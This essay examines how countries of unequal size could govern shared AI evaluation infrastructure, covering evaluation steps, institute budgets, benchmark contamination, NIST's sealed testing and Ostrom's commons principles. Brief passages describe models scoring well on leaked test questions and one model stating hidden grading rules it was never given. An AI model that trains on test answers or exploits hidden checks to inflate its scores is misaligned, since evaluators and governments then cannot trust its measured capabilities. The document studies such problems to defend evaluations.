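# How countries of different size can govern shared AI evaluation infrastructure

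## What is AI evaluation infrastructure, and why would countries share it?

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it fails and what risks it poses. Developers test their own models before release, and since 2023 several governments have set up public institutes to test those models independently. This testing requires computing power, access to the models, test questions, software, specialists, native speakers of the languages involved, and money, as well as agreements that keep these available from year to year. Together, these make up evaluation infrastructure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses much the same definition, counting contracts and institutions as infrastructure along with chips.

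Very few countries have the full set. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have very unequal numbers of people, funding and expertise, so sharing infrastructure raises the questions of who can use it, who makes decisions about it and who pays for it.

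### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an institute in Nairobi wants to know whether a new model can write phishing messages in Kiswahili that would trick people into revealing their mobile-money PINs. This example is hypothetical, but Kenyan researchers did build fraud and phishing tasks for a joint test in 2025. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's first guidance for outside evaluators, sets out an order of steps that fits this case fairly well.

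The institute first defines the risk it is testing for. A model may be able to write a persuasive scam but refuse to, and a message that looks persuasive to a researcher may fool nobody. NAAIMES wants evaluators to decide in advance exactly what they are measuring and why. This step needs almost no computing, but it does need people who know how fraud works in Kenya.

The institute next needs test questions. Using an existing benchmark (a standard set of test items) would be cheaper than writing one, but one for scams in Kiswahili may not exist. In that case, the institute writes a few hundred requests of its own, each with a rubric (written criteria for marking the answer). Native speakers do most of this work. The institute keeps the questions secret, as a held-out test set, because if they enter a later model's training data, a high score may only mean that the model has seen them before.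 Evaluators call this contamination.

The institute then needs access to the model. A paid account may be enough, or the developer may grant special access by agreement. The institute must also choose whether to test only the model or also the application built on it. Most people use a model through an application with its own filters and instructions, and *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, argues for testing the application too.

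Running the test uses most of the computing. Software such as Inspect, from the UK's institute, or Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, sends the questions to the model and records the answers. Careful evaluators repeat each question because answers vary. They also try several phrasings, because a model that refuses one may comply with another. This search for a model's best performance is called capability elicitation, and evaluators who skip it can badly underrate a model.

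Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so a second language model usually scores them against the rubric. NAAIMES calls for comparing its scores with human judgements on a representative sample. This check is especially important in Kiswahili because, according to Adan and colleagues, automated scoring in the 2025 joint test of AI agents was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The institute therefore needs its native speakers again to judge the sample.

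Finally, it publishes the results. Canada's institute, in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (published by its parent ministry, ISED), wants evaluators to report the purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, and the uncertainty. For example, a score of 83 on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89, so a rival model that scores 87 may be no better. Publishing takes little hardware, but the agreement that gave access to the model may restrict the right to publish.

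### What access to a model allows

Most outside evaluators can only send a model prompts and read its replies. That is enough for the phishing test and for many other measurements of what a model does when asked. This access does not show how the model arrived at its answer or what it would do with prompts that nobody tried.

Evaluators with access to a model's internal workings can examine the computations behind an answer. They can also retrain the model slightly to remove its refusals and see what it then does, or search systematically for inputs that defeat its safeguards. Following earlier research on audits, Adan and colleagues argue that inputs and outputs alone are not enough to evaluate many safety properties rigorously, though this limits only evaluations that set out to assess those properties. Anyone with the hardware to run a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that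 make up a trained model) can get this deeper access, but the developer of a closed model decides who gets it.

When a model is tested also matters. The British institute tests the most powerful models before release. The African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied document no pre-release access, so their evidence arrived after developers had decided to release the models.

### AI institutes and their budgets

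An AI safety or security institute is a public body, or a centre with a government mandate, that evaluates advanced AI, researches how to evaluate it and advises its government. Most do not regulate. Australia's, for example, is part of the industry department and only gives advice. The EU's member of the Network, the AI Office, is an exception because it also enforces EU rules on AI models. The institutes' names also vary, with Britain's now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American one called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

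UK AISI has far more resources than CAISI. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing. Its parent ministry, DSIT, allotted it £240 million for the four years to 2029/30 (*£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*), and in October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The US administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026), but Congress has to agree.

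Australia's institute has A$29.9 million over four years, including only A$3.5 million in its start-up year, and Canada's has $50 million over five years, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*. Singapore AISI works with a university centre funded by a $50 million grant, presumably in Singapore dollars, though the centre's research extends beyond AI safety.

### Three senses of size

A country can be large in population, economic weight or technical capacity. Population affects how many people an AI system may harm, and often how many languages and local uses need testing. Economic weight determines how much a country can pay, and probably how much a developer cares about keeping access to its market. Technical capacity is the staff, computing and access to models that an institute can use.

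The three come apart quickly. Singapore has about six million people and Kenya more than fifty million. Yet Singapore was among the leaders of all three joint tests that the Network has published, including the one in July 2025 that it led with the UK and Japan, as NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) records. For Kenya, Adan and colleagues found no documented run of a model in any of them. (Reports may leave things out, so the absence of a record is weak proof that nothing happened.)

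Wealth alone does not explain which countries can evaluate models. Singapore's economy is several times Kenya's, but Canada is also a high-income country and, like Kenya, has no documented model run, perhaps by choice. The United States has an economy about eight times Britain's, yet CAISI's budget of $11.0 million is roughly an eighth of what UK AISI gets in a year. Budgets leave out whatever an institute can borrow from other agencies, so the real gap in capacity may be narrower. India, the world's most populous country and one of its largest economies, has no institute in the Network, although the joint test of July 2025 covered Hindi and Telugu.

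### Reasons to share

Cost is the obvious reason to share, but it matters more for some tests than others. Simple tests are cheap, while the expensive ones involve agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps and use tools along the way. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents, gives some prices, as do *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) and *EarlyEval* (2026), which are both about making such tests cheaper, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

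| Evaluation | Approximate cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on about 1,000 safety tasks | $50 to $500 | *Risky-Bench* |
| One agent on eight agent benchmarks | $800 (median) | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| One frontier model on a benchmark of software tasks with images | up to $2,200 or more | *EarlyEval* |
| One agent reproducing 20 research papers | $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, one run each | $40,000 | Hugging Face |
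| The same, eight runs each | $320,000 | Hugging Face |

Many of these prices are for models from 2024 and 2025, so they are a better guide to proportions than to current prices. The last row includes eight repeats because agents perform inconsistently. Hugging Face cites a case in which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. A $320,000 round of tests is less than half a percent of UK AISI's annual funding, but it would have taken more than a tenth of the Australian institute's budget in its start-up year. Newer models will soon replace the ones tested.

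A poor institute can run smaller tests, and sometimes it should. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute advises evaluators with little time or computing power to start with light tests and go deeper where they find a signal. But smaller tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and evaluators cap how many an agent may use. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI raised the cap on cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The longest task that the best models could complete 80% of the time went from one that would take a skilled human about 2 hours to one that would take about 14. A single attempt at 50 million tokens uses a third of what *Risky-Bench* needed to run all its thousand tasks on one model. An institute that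 can afford only the lower cap may tell its government that a model is much less dangerous than it is.

The same result is also a good reason to use common methods. Two institutes that ask the same questions but set different caps could score the same model at two hours and at fourteen hours, and their governments would then argue over a difference in settings. NAAIMES holds that scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should always match when evaluators compare models, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to get the best performance from each model.

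Evaluators also duplicate much of their spending. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run overlapping tests on overlapping models, then publishing little more than a final score. If they released the full records, the next group could spend its money on new questions. Sharing records matters most for tests of agents, because the usual shortcut of running only a sample of the test questions cuts costs by a factor of just 2 to 3.5, compared with 100 to 200 for older question-and-answer tests.

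Countries may also want to share evaluation infrastructure because no single institute covers every language and local use. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for the Eticas Foundation, which does such audits and so has an interest in reporting a shortage, but their count would have to be far too low for there to be no shortage. They also argue that the institutes study the most advanced models and neglect the welfare and hospital systems already in use. If they are right, much of the shortage would remain even if the institutes shared their present tools more widely.

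### Reasons to hold back

A held-out test set loses its value if it leaks, and every additional holder makes a leak more likely. In this respect it resembles fisheries and forests, which economists call common-pool resources. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of test questions from the public, and suggests that impartial bodies such as the Network's members are well placed to hold them.

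Some evaluation material is itself dangerous. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain correct answers, and a full report on how testers got around a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. ISED would let vetted governments and evaluators see more of this material than the public does. Each country would still have to judge whether its partners can keep it secret.

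A country can share a test without handing over the questions. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, launched a programme that runs outside models on unseen data in a sealed environment, starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, 2026). This protects the data but leaves everyone who submits a model dependent on the host.

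Smaller countries' main reason to share is to reduce their dependence on others. All twelve African projects in the study by Adan and colleagues relied on temporary resources such as grants or free computing credits. A host country may also have aims that the countries using its infrastructure do not share. The American budget request for CAISI lists among its purposes, in the words of Gates and Szakal, "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A country that relied on CAISI for its testing would have to consider what happens when its interests conflict with that purpose.

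### What counts as participation

For governance, a country participates in a shared project when it influences decisions about which risks to test, how to score the answers, who runs the models and what to publish. Attending meetings, translating questions or marking answers does not by itself give a country this influence. Adan and colleagues reserve the word "authority" for it and divide it in two. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests, how it scores the answers and how it analyses the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the evaluation needs.

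One of their cases shows that a lack of influence can have little to do with hardware. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a Barcelona-led study of AI in fetal ultrasound, which ran entirely on one consumer-grade graphics card. Ten African clinicians and researchers are listed as co-authors and credited with collecting images, but none helped with the design or analysis.

Across the twelve projects, African teams that had authority over design but not full control of the infrastructure reached partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues concede that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, and twelve cases is a small sample. The two projects with both kinds of authority reached high independence with modest resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time under a foundation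 grant. SAfriSenti, a South African study of how well models recognise sentiment in local languages, used its universities' own machines, some rented cloud computing and volunteer annotators, and had no outside funding.

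## Which parts of it are used up when countries share them?

Two institutes can run the same testing software at once without interfering with each other, but an hour of processor time used by one is unavailable to the other. A rule that suits one of these resources may be useless or even harmful for the other, so it helps to sort the parts of evaluation infrastructure by whether sharing uses them up before asking how countries should govern them.

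### Four types of goods

Economists sort goods into four types by whether one person's use leaves less for others and how hard it is to keep people out. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) gives examples of each. A doughnut is a private good, because eating it leaves none for anyone else and the baker can easily refuse to hand it over. A sunset is a public good, because watching it takes nothing from other people and nobody can fence it off. A country club is a club good, because it can turn people away, but one more member takes little from the others until the place gets crowded. An irrigation system is a common-pool resource, because the water one farmer takes is gone for the next and it is hard to stop people along the canal from taking some.

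Both properties are matters of degree. Hess and Ostrom also warn against confusing the type of a good with its ownership. Governments, companies and communities all own common-pool resources, some successfully and some not. Knowing the type of a good helps predict what can go wrong, but it doesn't settle who should be in charge.

| Part of the infrastructure | Does one user's share leave less for others? | How costly is it to keep users out? | Nearest type |
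|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hours | Yes | Low | Private good, or club good while a shared machine has spare hours |
| Expert and native-speaker time | Yes | Low | Private good |
| Access granted by developers | Little for paid accounts, probably more for access before release | Low, and the developer decides | Club good |
| Held-out test set | Not while it stays secret | Low before a leak, very high after one | Club good, then common-pool resource |
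| Open-source evaluation software | No | High | Public good |
| Published methods and results | Hardly | High | Public good |

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) divides the resources behind AI into five layers (data, computing, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and calls computing the most clearly rival of them. Access to it is also easy to meter and to deny. A cluster that several countries share is a club good as long as it has idle hours, but once it fills up they need quotas or a queue. Hess and Ostrom list mainframe computers built for joint use among the possible common-pool resources. Although a password can easily keep strangers out, this classification makes sense among the members, who will find it much harder to exclude a partner government that helped to pay for the machine.

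People's time is scarce in the same way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three software engineers separately reviewed each of 1,699 problems to build SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. That comes to more than 5,000 reviews. An engineer or a Telugu speaker who is checking one country's questions cannot check another's at the same time, although training more people increases the supply.

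One more paying customer for a model takes almost nothing from the others. Access before release is probably scarcer, since the developer's staff must support each tester in the short time available. Both kinds of access are club goods, but the developer, not the countries, decides who gets them. A held-out test set is also a club good, because ten institutes can use the same secret questions without making them less useful, provided that no institute leaks them. Software such as Inspect, and the methods and results that institutes publish, are close to pure public goods.

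Much of the infrastructure therefore consists of club goods. Clubs usually fail by excluding people they could have admitted at almost no cost, and rarely because members use up what they share. For small countries, the terms of admission may matter more than quotas, except for computing and staff.

A good can also change its type. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) explains that, in the Ostroms' view, whether people can keep others from using a good depends on the technology and institutions of the time. *Collective Action and Public Participation in AI* (Kouper, Jolley and colleagues, 2025) likewise observes that AI can be a club, private or public good depending on its context. Test questions are an extreme case, because publishing them is enough to turn them from a club good into a common-pool resource without rules, which Hess and Ostrom would call open access.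 Anyone can then use the questions, including developers who train on them, and every model that learns the answers makes the test less useful to everyone else.

### How contamination destroys a test

Contamination usually starts when a team publishes its test questions and answers so that others can check and reuse them. Copies spread to code repositories, papers and forums. Developers then gather almost all the text they can find for training, and at that scale it is nearly inevitable that they collect test questions too, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). The model learns to predict this text, including the answers, so nobody can tell from its later score whether it recalled an answer or worked it out.

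SWE-bench Verified went through this whole process in about eighteen months. OpenAI published the test, which asks models to fix 500 real bugs from open-source software, in August 2024, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models. By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting them. It had used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. For some of the problems, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or details of the problem's wording. OpenAI dropped the test partly because of this contamination and partly because many of the problems turned out to be badly made.

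*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) documents a more severe case. The researchers tested four public base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. They showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including the reference solutions and, in one case, the original typo. It also reproduced 85% of a set of science questions and 80% of a set of school mathematics problems. For DeepSeek's comparable model, the figures were 9%, zero and about 1%.

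The researchers then recalculated the scores on all 20 tests, marking every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 77.95 to 76.48. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE might have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them. But it could also be too mild, because the researchers counted only complete word-for-word matches, so nobody can now say what ERNIE would have scored without the leak.

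Leaking test questions is the nearest thing in AI evaluation to overfishing. A developer whose model has seen the questions gets a better score, and the test becomes less useful to everyone who relies on it. The comparison is imperfect because fishing depletes the stock directly, while an institute can run a test a thousand times without damaging it if the questions stay secret. Leaks can also happen without anyone intending them, and their effect is uneven, since the same test may still work well for another model, such as DeepSeek's, if that model hasn't seen the questions. Unlike a fish stock, which can recover, a leaked question can't become secret again, so someone has to pay for a new one.

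Hiding only the marking scheme from the model during a test may not help either. Terminal-Bench, a test for agents, checks their work against rules that the instructions leave out. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without giving the range of each voice. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for this task, it stated all four ranges in the hidden check. When solving tasks normally, it mentioned rules it had not received on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

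### NIST's sealed tests

NIST's sealed testing programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), tries to keep test data from ever reaching a developer. NIST (2026) announced it in July and described two kinds of participant. A data provider supplies a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and a model provider submits a model. NIST runs the test, scores the model and publishes the result. The data provider learns how well models perform its task without running the test itself, and the model provider can compare its model with others on the same questions. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, an American category for sensitive material that is not secret.

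AITE keeps the test set a club good by giving participants scores while the questions stay with NIST and whoever supplied them. The programme is still small. According to NIST's (2026) road map, it started with three tests and results from one model, and it aims for hundreds of tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on human genome data and 3,000 on recognising emergencies in images. Computing is scarce here too, so NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.

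*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes of contamination, and a private test set closes only one of them, the leak of the questions themselves. A model's training data may also include the published documents, such as medical case reports, from which the evaluators wrote the questions. The data may include the outcome of an event that the model is supposed to forecast, or so many questions of the same pattern that a new one requires little reasoning. An agent may also find the answer during the test, on the web or in files left in its working environment. NIST's closed environment should help against that last route, but it can do little about what a model learned before the test. Where the model runs also matters, because if it stays on the developer's servers, the evaluators have to send the questions there.

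*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* warns that keeping a test secret to prevent leaks makes independent verification harder. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as checks that rejected correct solutions. If the test had been sealed, only the host and the data provider could have found those faults, and a country that received only a score would have had to trust that one of them had checked.

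### Whether a benchmark is a commons

To keep a test useful, someone must continually find leaks, retire spoiled questions and write new ones. This kind of work is the basis for treating knowledge as a commons. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, Hess and Ostrom (2007) grant that most knowledge is not used up the way fish are, and that people often gain when more of them share it. They still call it a commons, by which they mean a shared resource subject to social dilemmas, such as everyone waiting for someone else to pay. Levine, who contributed a chapter to their book, explains that they divide knowledge into ideas, artifacts such as databases, and facilities such as libraries and laboratories. Ideas cost nothing to pass on, but databases and libraries need storage, staff and money, which are limited.

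Garrido-Merchán reads Hess and Ostrom this way and applies the argument to benchmarks, calling them "non-rival in use" but "subtractable in maintenance". Anyone can download a benchmark without taking it from others, but if nobody maintains it, it becomes contaminated. On this view, a benchmark that its makers publish once and then abandon is only open access. It becomes a governed commons when it has clear rules for contributions, maintainers who answer to the community and a procedure for retiring contaminated questions. The full classification pairs each of the five layers with each of the eight principles that Ostrom drew from long-lasting local commons, giving forty combinations of resource and governance task.

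In *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, the economist Rufus Pollock argues that comparing knowledge to natural resources is misleading, because overuse cannot destroy knowledge and so the classic tragedy of the commons cannot occur. He thinks the real danger is that too few people do the work. Similarly, if ten people are guarding a city at night, one can safely nap, but if all ten reason this way, the city is undefended.

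For software and published methods, Pollock seems to be right. A thousand institutes could run Inspect without making it any worse, though it may lack somebody to fix its bugs. "Subtractable in maintenance" blurs this, because the scarce resource is the maintainer's time, and the benchmark itself decays from neglect however many people use it. Linåker and Runeson (2022), in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*, reach a similar view from three shared-data projects, on roads, a research facility's control systems and Swedish job adverts. They conclude that a digital commons has to attract both users and contributors, whereas a natural one has to restrain its users. Rationing access to software would therefore work against preserving it.

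Pollock's argument does not work for held-out test sets, because it assumes that knowledge becomes more valuable as it spreads. A test question loses its value once models have been trained on the answer, so one careless user who leaks it can ruin it for everyone. The older analysis of fisheries, including its concern with limits on access, fits test sets quite well. It also fits pooled computing hours, where heavy use by one country leaves less for the others. Calling the whole infrastructure a commons is harmless if the word only means that a group manages it together, but the same remedy will not suit every part.

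### Best contributor, sum or weakest member

Shared goods can be under-provided in different ways, depending on how members' efforts combine. For some goods, only the best single effort counts. For others, the efforts add up, and for a third group the result is only as good as the weakest effort. Economists who study public goods have long separated these cases because the incentives differ, especially when members are unequal.

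The value of auditing a public benchmark depends on the most capable contributor. Once OpenAI had shown that models could recite parts of SWE-bench Verified, every other laboratory and government could use the finding, and ten shallower audits together would not have been as useful. It makes sense for the countries with the most capacity to do this work. The others lose only some influence, because the auditor chooses what to audit. For example, the strongest institute may have no interest in auditing the Hindi benchmarks that India needs checked.

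The range of available tests depends on the sum of contributions. AITE can reach its hundreds of tests only if many data providers each bring one or two. Every dataset adds to the range, whoever supplies it, so the range shrinks when members leave the work to others. Small countries can also contribute more than a simple sum suggests, because a thousand more questions in English do not replace missing ones in Kiswahili. A member with a small budget may therefore supply something that rich members cannot easily buy.

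The secrecy of a shared test set depends on the member with the weakest security. Angulo and colleagues note that such a set is compromised as soon as it becomes reachable online. One badly configured server is enough to expose it. Suppose, for illustration, that the Network's ten members each hold a copy and that each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If instead nine members have a risk of 0.1% each and the tenth has a risk of 10%, the total is about 11%. Almost all of that comes from the tenth member, so further security spending by the other nine would barely reduce it.

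Rich members therefore have a selfish reason to pay for a poor member's security. They also have a reason to refuse that member a copy of the test set, because refusing costs less and keeps the member dependent on them. With a single host modeled on AITE, the test set can leak from only one place instead of ten, but the other members then have to trust that host with questions they may have written themselves.

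## Do the rules that preserve local commons work among unequal countries?

Countries that share computing hours and held-out test sets face problems that fishing and farming villages have dealt with for centuries, because the hours can run out and a leak can ruin a test set. Researchers have studied which village rules work and why, but most of their evidence comes from small groups within one country. Countries differ far more in wealth and power than most villagers do.

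### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin published an essay in Science called "The Tragedy of the Commons", about a pasture open to everyone. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose ten herders use the pasture, and each extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 15 worth of damage to the grass. The damage falls on all ten herders equally, so the owner bears only 1.5 of it and comes out 8.5 ahead. Every herder therefore has the same reason to add a cow, but once all ten have done so, each has earned 10 and lost 15. Hardin concluded that only government control or private ownership could save such a pasture.

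The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career showing that people who share a resource can manage it themselves. *Revisiting the Commons*, a 1999 review in *Science* by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, distinguishes open access, where nobody enforces any rights, from group property, where a group holds the rights and can exclude outsiders. Hardin's pasture is a case of open access. Real herders can talk to each other, agree on a limit and punish those who exceed it, and people have managed shared resources this way for thousands of years.

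The review compares grasslands in northern Asia. In the Mongolian part, where herders had kept their group property and moved between seasonal pastures, about a tenth of the land had degraded. Russia and China had imposed state-owned collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided pasture among households. About three-quarters of the Russian part and more than a third of the Chinese part had degraded. Three countries are too few to rule out other causes, but the comparison counts against the idea that only the state or private owners can protect a pasture.

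Countries that share a resource need to divide up its use as well as limit the total. Catch limits protected the halibut of the north Pacific for decades, but boats still raced for a share of the permitted catch, which was wasteful and dangerous. Countries that capped the total monthly hours on a shared computer without dividing them up might see a similar rush at the start of each month.

### Irrigation in Nepal

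Ostrom and her colleagues studied irrigation in Nepal, where farmers have long built their own canals, with simple dams of mud, stone and trees. Donors replaced some of these with government-owned systems that had dams of concrete and steel. The researchers compared 97 farmer-owned systems with 21 government-owned ones by cropping intensity, which is 100% when all the land is in full use for one season and 300% when it is in full use for three.

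At the head of the canal, where the water arrives first, the average was 246% in the farmers' systems and 208% in the government's. At the tail, where farmers suffer when those upstream take too much, it was 237% and 182%. The tail was therefore 9 points behind the head in the farmers' systems and 26 points behind in the government's. Government ownership and modern dams were each associated with less water at the tail, even after the researchers allowed for the system's size, the slope, differences in farmers' incomes and other sources of water.

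One such project, the Chiregad system, replaced five farmer-run systems. Its designers concentrated on the engineering and didn't learn the farmers' rules for sharing water and work. Chiregad has never supplied water consistently to more than two of the villages the old systems served, and farm output is lower than before.

Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner offered an explanation in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (1993) for why a better dam would deliver less water. A mud dam needs constant repair, and farmers at the head cannot do it all themselves. They need help from farmers at the tail, who will work only if they get water in return. A concrete dam needs much less repair, so farmers at the head can take what they want and ignore everyone below them.

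This may be the most useful finding for unequal countries, because it concerns a group where some members have a large natural advantage. A country with plenty of computing power is like the upstream farmers. It has a reason to share with Kenya as long as it needs Kenyans to write and check questions in Kiswahili. If machine translation became good enough to replace them, Kenya would lose much of its bargaining power.

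### The eight design principles

Ostrom looked for specific rules that all the successful groups had in common and did not find any. Some groups took turns, others had quotas or closed seasons. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight more general features, the design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users get is in proportion to what they put in.
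3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties for breaking a rule depend on how serious the breach is and on its context.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, local bodies work within larger ones.

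Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, explain that these features work mainly by reducing uncertainty. A farmer who can see that the neighbours are taking only their share of the water has less reason to take extra before they do, and trust can grow as a result.

The principles allow different ideas of fairness. The review describes irrigation communities in New Mexico's Taos Valley that normally divide both water and work by the amount of land each member owns. In a drought, they instead divide the water so that every member has enough to survive. A group with rich and poor members can therefore satisfy the second principle without always giving the most to those who contribute the most.

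### How well the principles have held up

Cox and colleagues tested the principles against 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. They searched academic databases, journals and a library on the commons at Indiana University, where Ostrom worked, then followed up references. Two people rated each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the lower rating counted when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. The 46 detailed field studies averaged 3.85 and the nine theoretical works averaged 2.33, so much of the opposition came from theoretical arguments.

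The reviewers then took 77 cases from the detailed studies. For each, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles in two, and left a blank wherever a study was unclear. The table gives the share of cases that succeeded, calculated from the reviewers' counts.

| Principle | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
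|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Someone monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. Monitors answer to users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
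| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nested bodies | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The evidence is strongest for accountable monitors. In Jylachitti, Nepal, for example, households themselves paid and supervised two forest guards. In Dhulikhel, also in Nepal, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no part in supervising them, and by the end of the study people were starting to take too much from the forest. The evidence is next strongest for proportional benefits, though only 22 cases gave enough information to judge them.

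Nesting did worst, and it is the only principle whose link with success is not statistically significant at the 5% level. This is a problem for applying the principles internationally, because nesting deals most directly with large systems. But people managing a single village forest may have little need for larger bodies, so these cases are probably a weak test of nesting.

A more general problem is how researchers chose their cases. *Governing the Commons for two decades* (Berge and van Laerhoven, 2011) describes how Ostrom worked from existing case studies and measured success by long survival. A fishery may have survived for centuries mainly because it was remote and few outsiders wanted its fish, rather than because of its rules. Scholars also write about places that interest them, so nobody knows how well the published cases represent the rest. Oran Young and Fikret Berkes, specialists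 in environmental governance, have both questioned whether Ostrom's principles apply to systems larger than the ones she derived them from.

The 2010 review only partly addresses this, because it includes failures as well as successes but still draws all its cases from published studies of community management. The 31 studies that never mention Ostrom's principles were, if anything, slightly more favourable to them than the rest (3.97 on average, against 3.60), so the results don't suggest that scholars who admire Ostrom notice her principles mainly where things go well.

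Cause and effect are harder to separate. One study of 95 community forests in India found that those with a guard were in worse condition, and concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Success can also lead to better governance, because a community that is doing well may find it easier to hold meetings and settle disputes. Cox and colleagues recommend treating the principles as features that make success more likely but don't guarantee it, which the evidence supports for villages.

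### Who pays when members are unequal

Ostrom's principles mostly concern maintaining something that already exists, but a shared test suite has to be built first. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who benefit from a shared good whether or not they pay for it will usually leave the cost to others. He made an exception for groups in which one member gains so much that it would pay the whole cost alone. The others can then benefit without paying, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. He and Richard Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in NATO in the 1960s, where the larger allies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

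Suppose a test suite costs 10 to build and five countries could use it. One large country values it at 12, and four small ones value it at 3 each. The large country gains 2 by building it alone, so it does. Each small country then gains 3 without paying anything. No small country would have built it alone, because it would have paid 10 for something worth 3.

Now suppose that the large country values the suite at only 8. It would lose 2 by building the suite alone, so no country builds it alone, although it is worth 20 to the five countries together. If they shared the cost, with the large country paying 6 and each small one paying 1, every country would gain 2. But countries would still be tempted to free-ride. If one small country refuses to pay, the large one can cover the missing 1 and still gain 1. If two refuse, the large country's gain falls to zero and it has no reason to go ahead.

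In this example, the four small countries could build the suite themselves, although Olson's argument seems to leave them waiting for a large one. They value the suite at 12 between them, so they could pay 2.5 each and gain 0.5 each. The large country would then be the free rider. This arrangement would be fragile, because if one of the four left, the other three would each have to pay about 3.3 for something worth 3 to them.

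A country that pays for a suite alone also chooses its content. Suppose the large country can spend its 10 on either of two suites. A suite on cyberattacks in English is worth 12 to the large country and 1 to each small one, while a suite in five languages is worth 11 to the large country and 4 to each small one. The large country builds the English suite, even though the five-language suite is worth more in total (27 compared with 16), because its own net gain is 2 from the English suite and only 1 from the other. In Adan and colleagues' terms, its infrastructure authority has also given it design authority.

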